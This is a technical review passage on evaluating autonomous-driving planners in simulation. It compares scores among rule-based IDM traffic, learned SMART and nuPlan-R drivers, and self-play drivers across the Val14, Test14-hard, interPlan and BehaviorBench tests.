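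| PLUTO | Imitation of people, then PDM-Closed's scoring step | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of people | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation of people | 84.6 | 76.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The tuned version beats PDM-Closed, so the finding about 15 candidates does not hold for every learned planner. Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend its reward for general use, because a similar reward made the driving worse in early experiments in CARLA. The tuned version's extra 2.5 points therefore may not reflect better driving elsewhere.

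All six planners score lower among IDM drivers than among replayed cars. Planners that imitate people learn from recordings, and IDM traffic looks different from recorded traffic, so the lower scores can be consistent with the complaint that IDM drivers are too easy. PlanTF's main difficulty among IDM drivers was making progress along the route. Its progress fell from 91% to 77% of the human's, while its no-collision sub-score rose slightly, from 94.2 to 95.2.

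CaRL and PDM-Closed each lost only 0.7 points. CaRL's earlier training among IDM drivers may explain its small drop, but PDM-Closed had no training. A small drop is therefore not enough to show that a planner has learned how IDM drivers behave. A better check would be to retrain CaRL on log replay alone and compare its scores among IDM drivers with those of the original version.

### Easy drivers or easy scenarios

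A high score can mean that the drivers were accommodating or that the scenario required little of the planner. The second explanation clearly matters on Val14, where a planner that can't change lanes gets a nearly perfect score. Hallgarten and colleagues also checked the Val14 lane-change scenarios where PDM-Closed had scored below 90 and found that none of the routes required a lane change.

The 80 scenarios in interPlan are nuPlan scenes altered by hand to make them harder. In 50 of them, the tested vehicle has to deal with a construction site, an accident, jaywalking pedestrians or a parked car. In the other 30, it has to change lanes in light, medium or dense traffic.

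The lane-change scenarios also vary the drivers. A conservative driver is nuPlan's usual IDM driver, which brakes as soon as the tested vehicle enters the driver's lane. An assertive driver reacts only once the tested vehicle is fully in the lane. If crossing the line takes 2 seconds, an assertive driver travelling 5 m/s faster than the tested vehicle gets another 10 m closer before braking. Nine scenarios have only conservative drivers, nine have only assertive ones, and twelve mix the two. Distelzweig and colleagues object that both types are still IDM drivers and differ only in when they react.

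| Planner | Val14 | interPlan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 |
| Plain IDM | 77 | 31 |
| IDM with MOBIL lane changes | 75 | 31 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 |

PDM-Closed lost 50 points on interPlan, although the drivers still used the IDM. It did worst in the five kinds of obstacle scenario, where the drivers had not become more assertive, averaging 30 there and 62 in the lane changes. The scenarios therefore seem to explain most of the drop. Tests by Distelzweig and colleagues support this explanation, since PDM-Closed, again among IDM drivers, scored 64 in random scenes and 24 in highly interactive ones. Some of the drop also comes from stricter scoring, because interPlan gives zero to a vehicle that gets stuck behind an obstacle.

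Even in interPlan's lane-change scenarios, a planner that never reaches the lane it is supposed to enter can outscore one that often does. PDM-Closed scored 62 without once reaching that lane. The planner with MOBIL reached it in 52% of scenarios but had more collisions and averaged 54.

There is less evidence on drivers. Hallgarten and colleagues report that the MOBIL planner did well among conservative drivers. Some of its collisions happened because it wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake. In one example, an assertive driver ran into it. This planner did rely on IDM-like behaviour, because MOBIL forecasts how the car behind will respond. But the published scores are split by traffic density, not by type of driver, so they do not show how many points the planner lost because of this.

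To measure the drivers' effect separately, a test builder has to keep the scene fixed and change only the drivers. InterPlan allows this. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which uses InterPlan to test planners, describes its separate settings for the starting scene, traffic density, destination and driver behaviour. The same principle applies when researchers replace IDM drivers with learned ones, a change that generally lowers planners' scores.

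### Signs that a planner is exploiting the drivers

nuPlan does not score how hard the car behind must brake for a planner, so that is a good place to start. Because the IDM overreacts to cut-ins, it is better to calculate the steady braking that would just avoid contact than to use the IDM driver's own braking. In the earlier example of a 15 m cut-in, this was only 0.8 m/s². Pulling in 5 m ahead of the same car requires 2.5 m/s², starting immediately. A planner that often leaves gaps that short relies on other drivers to react instantly.

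With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the driver in the 5 m example would close 7.5 m before braking and hit the tested vehicle. The tester can rerun the same scenes with drivers who react more slowly or drive more assertively, and count how many merges end in a collision. A planner that leaves enough room should have few additional collisions. If it has many, its original result depended on the drivers' quick reactions.

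The collision count should include collisions that nuPlan does not classify as at-fault. If a new version of a planner completes more merges with the same at-fault collision rate, but other cars hit it from behind more often, it may be pulling out in front of them. Such collisions will be rare among IDM drivers, so the tester may only see them in log replay or after adding a reaction delay. Many rear-end collisions in log replay are artifacts of the replay, so only those that occur soon after a lane change are worth examining.

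The risk is higher if the planner was trained among IDM drivers or uses the IDM to predict how other drivers will respond, so it also helps to check for this. A tester can change the drivers' time gap or braking limit to values that were not used in training. If a modest change, such as reducing the time gap from 1.5 s to 1.0 s, causes new collisions, the planner has probably adapted to one particular setting. If the planner only waits longer for a gap, it may be responding sensibly to denser traffic.

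## Replacing the rule-based drivers and running the same planners again

In late 2025, two teams replaced nuPlan's IDM drivers with learned ones and retested existing planners. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART in October, and in November Peng and colleagues introduced nuPlan-R, in which a diffusion model controls some of the cars. Both teams kept nuPlan's scenarios and closed-loop score, so any change in a planner's score should come from the new drivers. Both concluded that testing planners in IDM traffic gives misleading results, but their own results differ on which planners are better.

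### SMART: choosing from a list of movements

In *SMART*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) adapted the method behind language models, which predict the next word of a text. They cut recorded paths into half-second pieces and grouped similar ones to get a fixed list of short movements. The version that Hagedorn and colleagues trained has 1,024 movements. A neural network uses each vehicle's recent motion, the road nearby and the other vehicles within 50 m to calculate, for every movement, the probability that the vehicle would make it next.

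Training adjusts the network to lower this sum over the recorded movements:

loss = −Σ ln p(recorded movement)

A movement adds 0.7 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it 0.05. Each movement starts where the last one ended, so small errors can build up until a car leaves the road. Hagedorn and colleagues therefore replaced the best-matching movement during training with a random choice from the six closest, which taught the network to recover from small deviations.

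nuPlan updates the scene ten times a second, but SMART makes a decision only twice a second. Each time, the network receives the current scene and the past second of motion, and every simulated vehicle carries out its single most probable movement for the next half second. A driver may therefore take up to 0.5 s to begin responding to a cut-in. If the tested vehicle is 5 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by up to 2.5 m in that time. Unlike an IDM driver, however, a SMART driver can respond before the merge, because the network's inputs include vehicles in the next lane.

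### nuPlan-R: removing noise from a future trajectory

A diffusion model generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, the program adds noise to recorded driving:

noisy value = α × recorded value + σ × ε

Here ε is random noise. As the noise level rises, α falls and σ grows, until almost none of the recording is left. The network learns to estimate ε, which lets it reverse this process and turn noise into plausible driving.

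An ordinary diffusion model gives the whole future the same noise level and finishes it all at once. If the tested vehicle brakes halfway through, the program has to discard the rest and start again. *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nexus, a model that avoids this by giving every vehicle a separate noise level at every moment. Past positions and goals have little noise, so they guide the rest. The next moment is nearly free of noise, while later ones are noisier. As each moment becomes free of noise, the simulator uses it and adds a new, noisy one at the end. When the tested vehicle acts unexpectedly, the program replaces its predicted position with the actual one, and the remaining steps adjust to the change.

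Peng and colleagues trained their own drivers on this design and update them ten times a second, five times as often as SMART. The model controls only the vehicles with the highest interaction scores:

score = w_d exp(−d/d₀) + w_v |v_rel| / max|v_rel| + w_h (1 − |cos Δθ|)

In this formula, d is the distance to the tested vehicle, v_rel is the relative speed and Δθ is the difference in heading. The distance d₀ and the three weights are settings. All other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

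The formula can score an important car too low. Suppose the weights are all 1 and d₀ is 20 m. A car 4 m away in the next lane, travelling at the same speed as the tested vehicle, scores 0.82. A car 60 m away, crossing at right angles with the highest relative speed in the scene, scores 2.05. If the model controls only a few vehicles, the neighbouring car might follow its recording and be unable to make room for a lane change. Whether this happens in nuPlan-R depends on the weights and on how many vehicles the model controls.

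### SMART lowers the scores but barely changes the order

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners and the recorded human drive on Val14 and on a harder set, Test14-hard. Cheng, Chen and colleagues created Test14-hard in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type in which it scored lowest.

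| Planner | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaRL | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| PLUTO | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| GameFormer | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| Plain IDM | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PlanCNN | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
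| DTPP | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| GC-PGP | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PDM-Open | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Urban Driver | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Recorded human drive | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

PDM-Hybrid is the competition-winning version of PDM-Closed with a learned component. PlanCNN, GC-PGP, PDM-Open and Urban Driver are older learned planners.

On Val14, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower among SMART drivers, and the average fall was 3.9 points. Hagedorn and colleagues also say that IDM traffic distorts the ranking, but the table gives little support for this. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

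ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a planner's two ranks and n is the number of planners. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For Val14, Σd² is 4.5, so ρ is 0.99. For Test14-hard, ρ is 0.98. GC-PGP and PDM-Open are the only pair of planners that swap places on Val14, and both are near the bottom.

A high correlation is easy to get when scores range from 51 to 93 and most shift by only a few points. It is less useful for ranking planners with close scores, such as CaRL and PDM-Closed. With SMART drivers on Val14, CaRL scores one point higher, which is too little to separate them. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compared two versions of another planner on the same set and got an uncertainty of about ±1.6 points for the difference.

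On Test14-hard, CaRL leads PDM-Closed by 9 points among IDM drivers and by 8 among SMART drivers, so the new traffic did not reveal the difference. Hagedorn and colleagues present the SMART result as the end of PDM-Closed's long lead, but Test14-hard handicaps PDM-Closed because it consists of that planner's worst scenarios. The CaRL in this test was also probably the version tuned to nuPlan's score, since its Val14 results match those that Jaeger and colleagues published for that version.

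Hagedorn and colleagues also report that planners that imitate people lose the most points in simple scenarios, while rule-based planners lose the most in hard ones. On Test14-hard, rule-based planners lost 4.5 points on average and imitators lost 2.8. But the rule-based average covers only two planners. The plain IDM planner lost 7 points, and PDM-Closed lost 2, which is less than the average imitator lost.

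### Most of the loss comes from following other cars

Hagedorn and colleagues also split the Val14 changes by type of scenario. The averages below are calculated from their figures for the 13 planners.

| Scenario type | Planners that improved | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a right turn | 8 | +1.6 |
| Changing lane | 10 | +1.5 |
| Passing a pick-up or drop-off area | 8 | +0.8 |
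| Crossing a junction with traffic lights | 6 | +0.2 |
| Starting a left turn | 4 | −1.3 |
| Stopping behind a car | 0 | −10.2 |
| Following a car in the same lane | 1 | −11.3 |
| Stationary in traffic | 1 | −11.5 |
| Driving behind a long vehicle | 0 | −13.8 |

Planners often scored higher in lane changes and right turns among SMART drivers than among IDM drivers, but usually not in left turns. The plain IDM planner gained 9 points in lane changes and 12 in pick-up and drop-off areas. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, this planner does worst among IDM drivers because neither the planner nor the drivers account for the next lane, whereas SMART drivers do. Low interaction scores in IDM traffic may therefore reflect the drivers' limitations more than the planner's.

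The large losses are harder to explain, because following a car requires little negotiation. Published sub-scores for SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes, offer a clue. *Driving is a Game*, which shares an author with the study by Hagedorn and colleagues, tested SPDM among both kinds of driver on Test14-hard. SPDM passed nuPlan's minimum-progress check in 94.9% of scenarios among IDM drivers, but in only 88.2% among SMART drivers. Failing the check means a score of zero for the scenario, so the extra failures could account for the whole fall in SPDM's score, from 80.8 to 75.0. Its no-collision sub-score rose slightly, from 97.2 to 97.8, so SPDM seems to have got stuck more often without crashing more.

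The breakdown by Hagedorn and colleagues shows a similar pattern. With SMART drivers instead of rule-based ones, 11 of the 13 planners made less progress on Val14, but five, including CaRL, had better collision sub-scores.

A planner might get stuck because it is too cautious, or because the simulated drivers block the road. Cars simulated with SMART sometimes stop at the roadside, as real ones do, but always choosing the most probable movement could also make traffic stand still for too long. Suppose a stationary driver has a 20% chance of moving off in any half second. If the simulator samples movements by probability, the driver moves off after about 2.5 s on average. If it always chooses the most probable movement, the driver stays put until the scene changes enough to make moving off more likely than staying.

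This explanation is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by rerunning the scenarios with randomly drawn movements, which the software from Hagedorn and colleagues allows, and comparing how long cars stand still in each version and in the recordings.

Changes within a single scenario type are also noisy. When following a car, PDM-Closed lost 14.1 points and PDM-Hybrid lost 4.4, even though PDM-Hybrid's learned component should not affect its driving in nuPlan. A ten-point gap between two planners in one scenario type may therefore be mostly noise.

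### Large swings in dense traffic

The planners' ranking changed much more in interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios. Each cell below shows the score among IDM drivers, then among SMART drivers. The last row is calculated from the results for all 13 planners.

| Planner | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain IDM | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
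| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| Rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Each density has only ten scenarios, so one scenario can move a planner's average by up to 10 points. The Val14 uncertainty was ±1.6 points with about 1,100 scenarios. It would be about ±17 with ten equally variable scenarios, and interPlan's scenarios probably vary more. DTPP's 49-point fall in dense traffic is too large to dismiss, since at least five of the ten scenarios must have scored lower. PDM-Closed's 16-point fall could be chance. Diffusion Planner lost 19 points in light traffic and gained 19 in medium traffic, which looks more like noise than a response to density.

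Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly when traffic becomes too difficult, while rule-based ones degrade gradually. The dense-traffic results fit this description, but PDM-Closed's score holds up partly because it never attempts the lane change. Hagedorn and colleagues also say that a lane change is often infeasible in dense SMART traffic. In those scenarios, a low score may mean only that the planner attempted the lane change.

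They attribute CaRL's loss in dense traffic to its training among IDM drivers. This is plausible, and Distelzweig and colleagues found that planners trained by self-play also adapt too closely to their training traffic. But PlanTF, which learned from recordings, dropped 32 points, compared with 37 for CaRL, so training among IDM drivers can't be the only cause of such drops. Retraining CaRL among SMART drivers and repeating the dense scenarios would test the explanation directly.

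The clearest change in ranking is between SPDM and BIBeR, the planner introduced in *Driving is a Game*. Both start from the same candidate trajectories. SPDM assumes that other drivers will keep their present speed and direction, while BIBeR uses a model trained on recordings to predict what they will do and estimates how they will respond to each candidate.

| Test | Drivers | SPDM | BIBeR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
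| Val14 | IDM | 92.7 | 89.8 |
| Val14 | SMART | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Test14-hard | SMART | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| interPlan lane changes | IDM | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| interPlan lane changes | SMART | 63.4 | 70.0 |

In the interPlan lane changes among SMART drivers, SPDM came too close to another vehicle in 10 of 30 scenarios and BIBeR in 4. Among IDM drivers, SPDM did so in 1 and BIBeR in none. *Driving is a Game* explains that models trained on human driving cannot reliably predict IDM cars, which puts BIBeR at a disadvantage in IDM traffic. The paper's main IDM tests therefore used a version of BIBeR that first filters out candidates by assuming constant speed and direction. The result suggests that IDM drivers can hide the benefit of predicting how people respond. But BIBeR's prediction model and the SMART drivers both learned from nuPlan recordings, so BIBeR might predict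 SMART drivers better than it would predict real ones.

### The two replacements favour different planners

Seven planners appear in both studies. The next table shows their Test14-hard scores, with log-replay scores for comparison. The log-replay scores come from Cheng and colleagues, except Diffusion Planner's, which comes from *Driving is a Game*.

| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM → SMART | Peng and colleagues: IDM → diffusion | Log replay |
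| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 76 → 74 | 75.2 → 67.3 | 65.1 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 → 72 | 76.1 → 67.4 | 66.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 → 63 | 68.8 → 75.7 | 76.0 |
| Plain IDM | 62 → 55 | 62.3 → 57.5 | 56.2 |
| PlanTF | 59 → 58 | 60.3 → 73.4 | 72.7 |
| GC-PGP | 43 → 41 | 42.8 → 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Urban Driver | 41 → 38 | 49.1 → 55.7 | 51.5 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 → 64 | 68.8 → 85.9 | 86.0 |

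The teams' IDM scores agree to within 1.5 points, except for Urban Driver, so the learned drivers probably caused most of the later disagreement. PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points among SMART drivers but loses to it by 6 among nuPlan-R's drivers. Replacing the IDM with SMART changed the order of these seven planners less than choosing a different learned driver did. The SMART ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the IDM ranking from the same study but only 0.64 with the nuPlan-R ranking.

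Peng and colleagues tested eight planners. On Test14-random, a set of ordinary scenarios, the planners ranked in the same order with IDM drivers as with diffusion drivers. On Test14-hard, the correlation was 0.71. They conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the IDM's simplified behaviour and that more realistic interaction brings out the strengths of learned planners.

The log-replay column suggests another explanation. The seven planners finish in the same order in log replay as in nuPlan-R, and their scores differ by only 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.3 points between nuPlan-R and IDM. PDM-Closed does about as badly among replayed cars, which cannot interact, so its lower score in nuPlan-R is not good evidence that it interacts poorly. Log replay and nuPlan-R also give similar scores in ordinary scenarios. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning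 for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, reported 89.2 for their Diffusion Planner in log replay and 82.9 among IDM drivers. In nuPlan-R it scored 88.5.

Peng and colleagues also introduced two measures, a success rate and a pass rate. The pass rate is the share of scenarios in which a planner scores above half on every core measure. On Test14-hard, it was 47% for PDM-Closed and 67% for PlanTF. But they report these rates only for nuPlan-R, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the new drivers rather than the new measure.

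### Possible reasons for the disagreement

nuPlan-R may favour planners that stay close to the recorded human's path. It replays the vehicles that its model does not control, and the goals that guide the other vehicles presumably come from the recording too. A planner that moves as the human did will find the same gaps at the same times, but a slower one may arrive after they have closed.

Open-loop scores, which measure closeness to the recording, support this. The table leaves out PDM-Hybrid, whose learned component raises only its open-loop score, and Diffusion Planner, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. RasterModel is a learned planner supplied with nuPlan.

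| Planner | Open-loop score, Test14-hard | Change from IDM to nuPlan-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PlanTF | 83.3 | +13.1 |
| Urban Driver | 76.9 | +6.7 |
| GC-PGP | 73.8 | +3.3 |
| RasterModel | 52.4 | −1.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 26.4 | −7.9 |
| Plain IDM | 20.1 | −4.8 |

The closer a planner's proposals are to the recording, the more its score tends to rise. But there are only six planners, and those that imitate people might also do better because the traffic is more familiar to them. The recorded human drive scores almost the same in nuPlan-R as in log replay, but this doesn't settle the matter, because perfectly realistic drivers would also behave as they did in the recording if the tested vehicle repeated the human's path.

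To separate these explanations, researchers could gradually give nuPlan-R's model control of all the vehicles, and then remove the goals. If PlanTF's lead over PDM-Closed disappears, the recording was probably helping PlanTF. They could also run SMART on only the vehicles that nuPlan-R selects and replay the rest. If the SMART scores then move towards the nuPlan-R scores, the replayed vehicles explain more of the disagreement than the type of model does.

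The choice of scenarios may also contribute. PDM-Closed scores almost the same in log replay as among IDM drivers on Val14, but on Test14-hard it scores 65 in log replay and 75 among IDM drivers. This gap could arise if Cheng and colleagues used log replay to find the planner's worst scenarios, because the set would then include failures that happen only when cars follow their recorded paths. Traffic close to the recording would reproduce many of those failures, but SMART traffic might develop differently and avoid them. Running both kinds of learned driver on hard scenarios chosen without PDM-Closed would show how much the choice of scenarios matters.

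SMART may also have put the imitating planners at a disadvantage. If its drivers hesitate too long or never make a less common choice, the traffic will differ from the recordings those planners learned from. Several runs with randomly drawn movements would show whether PlanTF and Diffusion Planner recover. SMART's half-second decisions are a less likely cause, but running nuPlan-R's model at the same rate would be a simple way to check.

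In another useful run, the tested vehicle would do something the human driver did not, such as brake gently on a clear road or pull out two seconds early. Researchers could then measure when the cars behind begin to slow down. This would show directly how reactive nuPlan-R's traffic is, without relying on any planner's score.

### Reporting a score among learned drivers

Researchers still use the IDM version of the test. *TerraZero* (2026) uses the official reactive Val14 score to show that its planner, trained only by self-play, outscores planners designed for nuPlan. *GRID-Planner* (October 2026) reports the official log-replay and IDM scores. One advantage of the IDM version is that others can closely reproduce its scores. *When the Score Becomes the Target* got 92.13 for PDM-Closed on Val14, compared with the published 92.12.

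A team that also reports a planner's score in traffic with learned drivers should name the driver model and version it ran. It should also state how many vehicles the model controls, what the other vehicles do, where any goals come from, how often the model selects a movement, and whether it always selects the most probable one. Publishing the log-replay and IDM scores for the same scenarios would let readers see whether the new traffic changes the result or mostly reproduces the result of one of the older tests.

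## Testing and training against several kinds of driver

The same planners ranked differently among SMART's drivers than among nuPlan-R's, so results from a test with only one learned driver still depend on which one the test builder chose. The test builder can instead run every planner among several kinds of driver and put the results in a table, with a row for each planner and a column for each kind of driver. Only the drivers should differ between columns.

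Each row shows how well a planner does overall and in its worst case. Comparing rows shows whether the planners' ranking depends on the drivers. If a planner scores much better with the type of driver it trained among than with the others, that suggests it has adapted to those drivers.

### Five planners and eight driver types

Distelzweig and colleagues published a table of this kind in May 2026 as part of their benchmark, BehaviorBench. The benchmark uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. They drew one set at random. For the other, the interactive set, they scored scenes on features such as how many cars crossed the tested vehicle's path and how long the time to collision stayed below 3 s. They halved the score if the route needed no turn or lane change, then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes.

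Three of the driver types are the IDM, SMART and log replay. The fourth is a self-play driver, trained with a reward for reaching its destination and penalties for colliding or leaving the road. The other four come from a second self-play network, and the tester can set its driving style to aggressive, normal, cautious or a mixture of all three. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs.

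A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination. Otherwise, its score is 20% comfort, 50% alignment with the lane and 30% closeness to the lane centre. These are the results for the random set, with averages calculated from the published scores:

| Planner | IDM | Self-play | SMART | Log replay | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Mixed | Average |
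| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain IDM | 55.4 | 59.1 | 52.9 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 42.2 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 63.9 | 67.1 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| SMART | 48.1 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Self-play | 58.1 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play | 69.1 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

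PDM-Closed and the self-play planner have almost the same average score, but PDM-Closed leads by 5.8 points among IDM drivers and trails by 3.8 in mixed traffic. The self-play planner also has a higher worst-case score, 52.3 compared with 47.7 for PDM-Closed. A test with only IDM drivers would have shown only PDM-Closed's lead.

Cautious traffic is the hardest for all five planners, and PDM-Closed's score drops the most, by 16 points from its IDM score. It reaches its destination in 68% of scenes among IDM drivers but 51% among cautious ones. It cannot change lanes, so a slow or hesitant driver ahead can hold it up until the scene ends. The cautious drivers aim to stay below 10 m/s (36 km/h). In one example, a cautious driver waits at the entrance to a junction for the whole scene, although the recorded driver entered without waiting. In HDSim, by contrast, aggressive traffic lowered most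 planners' scores more than cautious traffic did.

### The scoring also affects the order

The self-play planner reaches its destination far more often than PDM-Closed, even among IDM drivers, where PDM-Closed scores higher. One version of the self-play planner has a completion rate of 92%, against 68% for PDM-Closed. It loses this advantage in the overall score because it drives less smoothly, with a comfort score of 26 against 89, and keeps less closely to its lane. If the benchmark counted only completed drives, the self-play planner would lead in all eight columns of the random set. The change in the planners' ranking between IDM and mixed traffic therefore depends on the scoring formula as well as the drivers.

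On the interactive set, the self-play planner averages 45 across the eight columns and PDM-Closed averages 20. Part of this gap arises because Distelzweig and colleagues favoured scenes with a turn or lane change on the route, and PDM-Closed cannot change lanes.

The paper states that, leaving aside the combined planner, the self-play planner scored highest on this set against every driver type. The results table shows one exception, under log replay, where SMART scores 38.3 and the self-play planner averages 37.1 over three training runs (standard deviation 3.1). The detailed results give the self-play planner 39.7, apparently for one of those runs, so the two planners are too close to rank there.

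The combined planner has the highest score in 15 of the 16 columns. It drives like PDM-Closed unless all 15 of PDM-Closed's candidates score zero. In that case, it simulates each of the self-play network's eight most probable actions for 1 s and picks the best using the benchmark's own scoring formula. Its use of that formula may account for some of its lead.

The advantage nearly disappears in nuPlan, where Distelzweig and colleagues used a simpler version that takes the network's single most probable action. On Val14, the combined planner scores 92.5, PDM-Closed 92.1, and the self-play planner only 67. They report that the combined planner also beats PDM-Closed on interPlan, but only by 42.1 to 41.7, and the result of a single one of the 80 scenarios could change a score by more than that.

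### Self-play planners among unfamiliar drivers

A self-play planner trains only against copies of itself, so it can come to depend on how they behave. The table below shows how often each planner caused a collision on the interactive set.

| Planner | Among self-play drivers | Among IDM drivers | Log replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain IDM | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
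| SMART | 3.5% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 21.2% |

The self-play planner causes eight times as many collisions among IDM drivers as among copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues tested it at intervals during 100 billion steps of training, or more than 300 years of driving. Its collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while its rate among IDM drivers stayed about ten times as high and did not improve steadily. Training with a reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap. The researchers conclude that the planner has adapted too closely to its training partners.

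This seems to be only part of the explanation, because SMART was not trained by self-play and also causes four times as many collisions among IDM drivers. Self-play drivers seem to be good at avoiding other cars, which makes driving among them easier for most planners. But the self-play planner still has the largest increase in the table, eightfold, and it does worst of all the planners among replayed cars.

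*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a much simpler test. A car on a slip road had to merge into a single lane with eight other cars, and each car controlled only its acceleration. Yan and Liu trained one policy to control all nine cars and another to control only the merging car among IDM drivers. They tested both among copies of the first policy, IDM drivers and cars that held a constant speed, using 500 starting situations and five training runs.

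The policy trained among copies had no collisions or failed merges when tested among copies or IDM drivers. Across the tests, it also had fewer collisions and gentler acceleration than the policy trained among IDM drivers. Yan and Liu think the IDM-trained policy adapted too closely to its training data.

Self-play therefore doesn't always produce a planner that fails among unfamiliar drivers. In a single-lane merge, copies of the planner may share few habits that an IDM driver would break. The merge scenes also began with at least 4 s to collision between neighbouring cars. In BehaviorBench, cars steer, turn and cross one another's paths, so they have more chances to develop habits that other drivers don't share.

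### Adding a little human driving

Copies can settle on habits that work well among themselves but would surprise people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026) tests whether a small amount of recorded driving prevents this. A network first learns to imitate the recordings. A second network then trains by self-play, with a penalty for choosing different actions from the first:

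loss = self-play loss + 0.075 × KL(imitator, planner)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both networks give every action the same probability. The second network trained on 20 billion steps of simulated driving.

In 10,000 new scenes with replayed cars, adding 30 minutes of recordings reduced the share of scenes in which the planner caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. The next table covers ten runs of each of 200 scenes chosen for their many crossing paths. A planner succeeds if it reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

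| Human driving used | Caused a collision, log replay | Caused a collision, IDM | Success, log replay | Success, IDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

The training recordings helped more in tests with replayed cars than in tests with IDM drivers, where 30 minutes of data left the success rate unchanged. The replayed cars and the recordings come from the same Waymo dataset, so testing with log replay is close to testing with the same kind of driver used in training. Testing with replayed cars alone would have made the method look more general than it is.

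Variety in the training scenes made a larger difference. When tested among IDM drivers, the planner, which used no human data, caused collisions in 42.8% of runs after training on 10 scenes and in 3.8% after training on 50,000. Neither version had trained with IDM drivers. A team should therefore check that the planner has trained on enough different roads and starting positions before adding more driver types.

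The same study also trained planners among replayed cars. These planners caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed cars, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Planners can therefore adapt too closely to familiar drivers even when they are trained without self-play.

Collision rates from this study and BehaviorBench are not directly comparable. Both tested simple self-play planners in the PufferDrive simulator, in randomly chosen Waymo scenes with replayed cars. One reports at-fault collisions in 2.1% of scenes and the other in 9.5%. The studies trained their planners differently and used different rules for assigning blame. BehaviorBench counts some side-on and rear collisions during lane changes as at-fault, while this study counts only collisions with a vehicle in front.

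### Drivers with different priorities

GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, gives its simulated drivers different rewards during training. One driver may lose a lot for a collision and little for speeding, while another has the opposite priorities. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = Σ αₖ rₖ

Each rₖ measures a factor such as comfort or collisions, and αₖ is its weight. The network receives the weights as an input, so it learns to drive in many styles and encounters other cars that drive in different styles.

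Distelzweig and colleagues used this method for their aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. Each training driver received ten random settings, including a speed limit and a minimum time to collision. To check that the settings worked, they changed one setting at a time in the normal driver and ran that driver among IDM cars. Cutting the collision penalty by 90% raised the driver's at-fault collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9%. Halving its speed limit reduced its average speed by 2.2 m/s. Reducing the reward for lane alignment had almost no effect, so a tester can't assume that every setting changes the behaviour it is named after.

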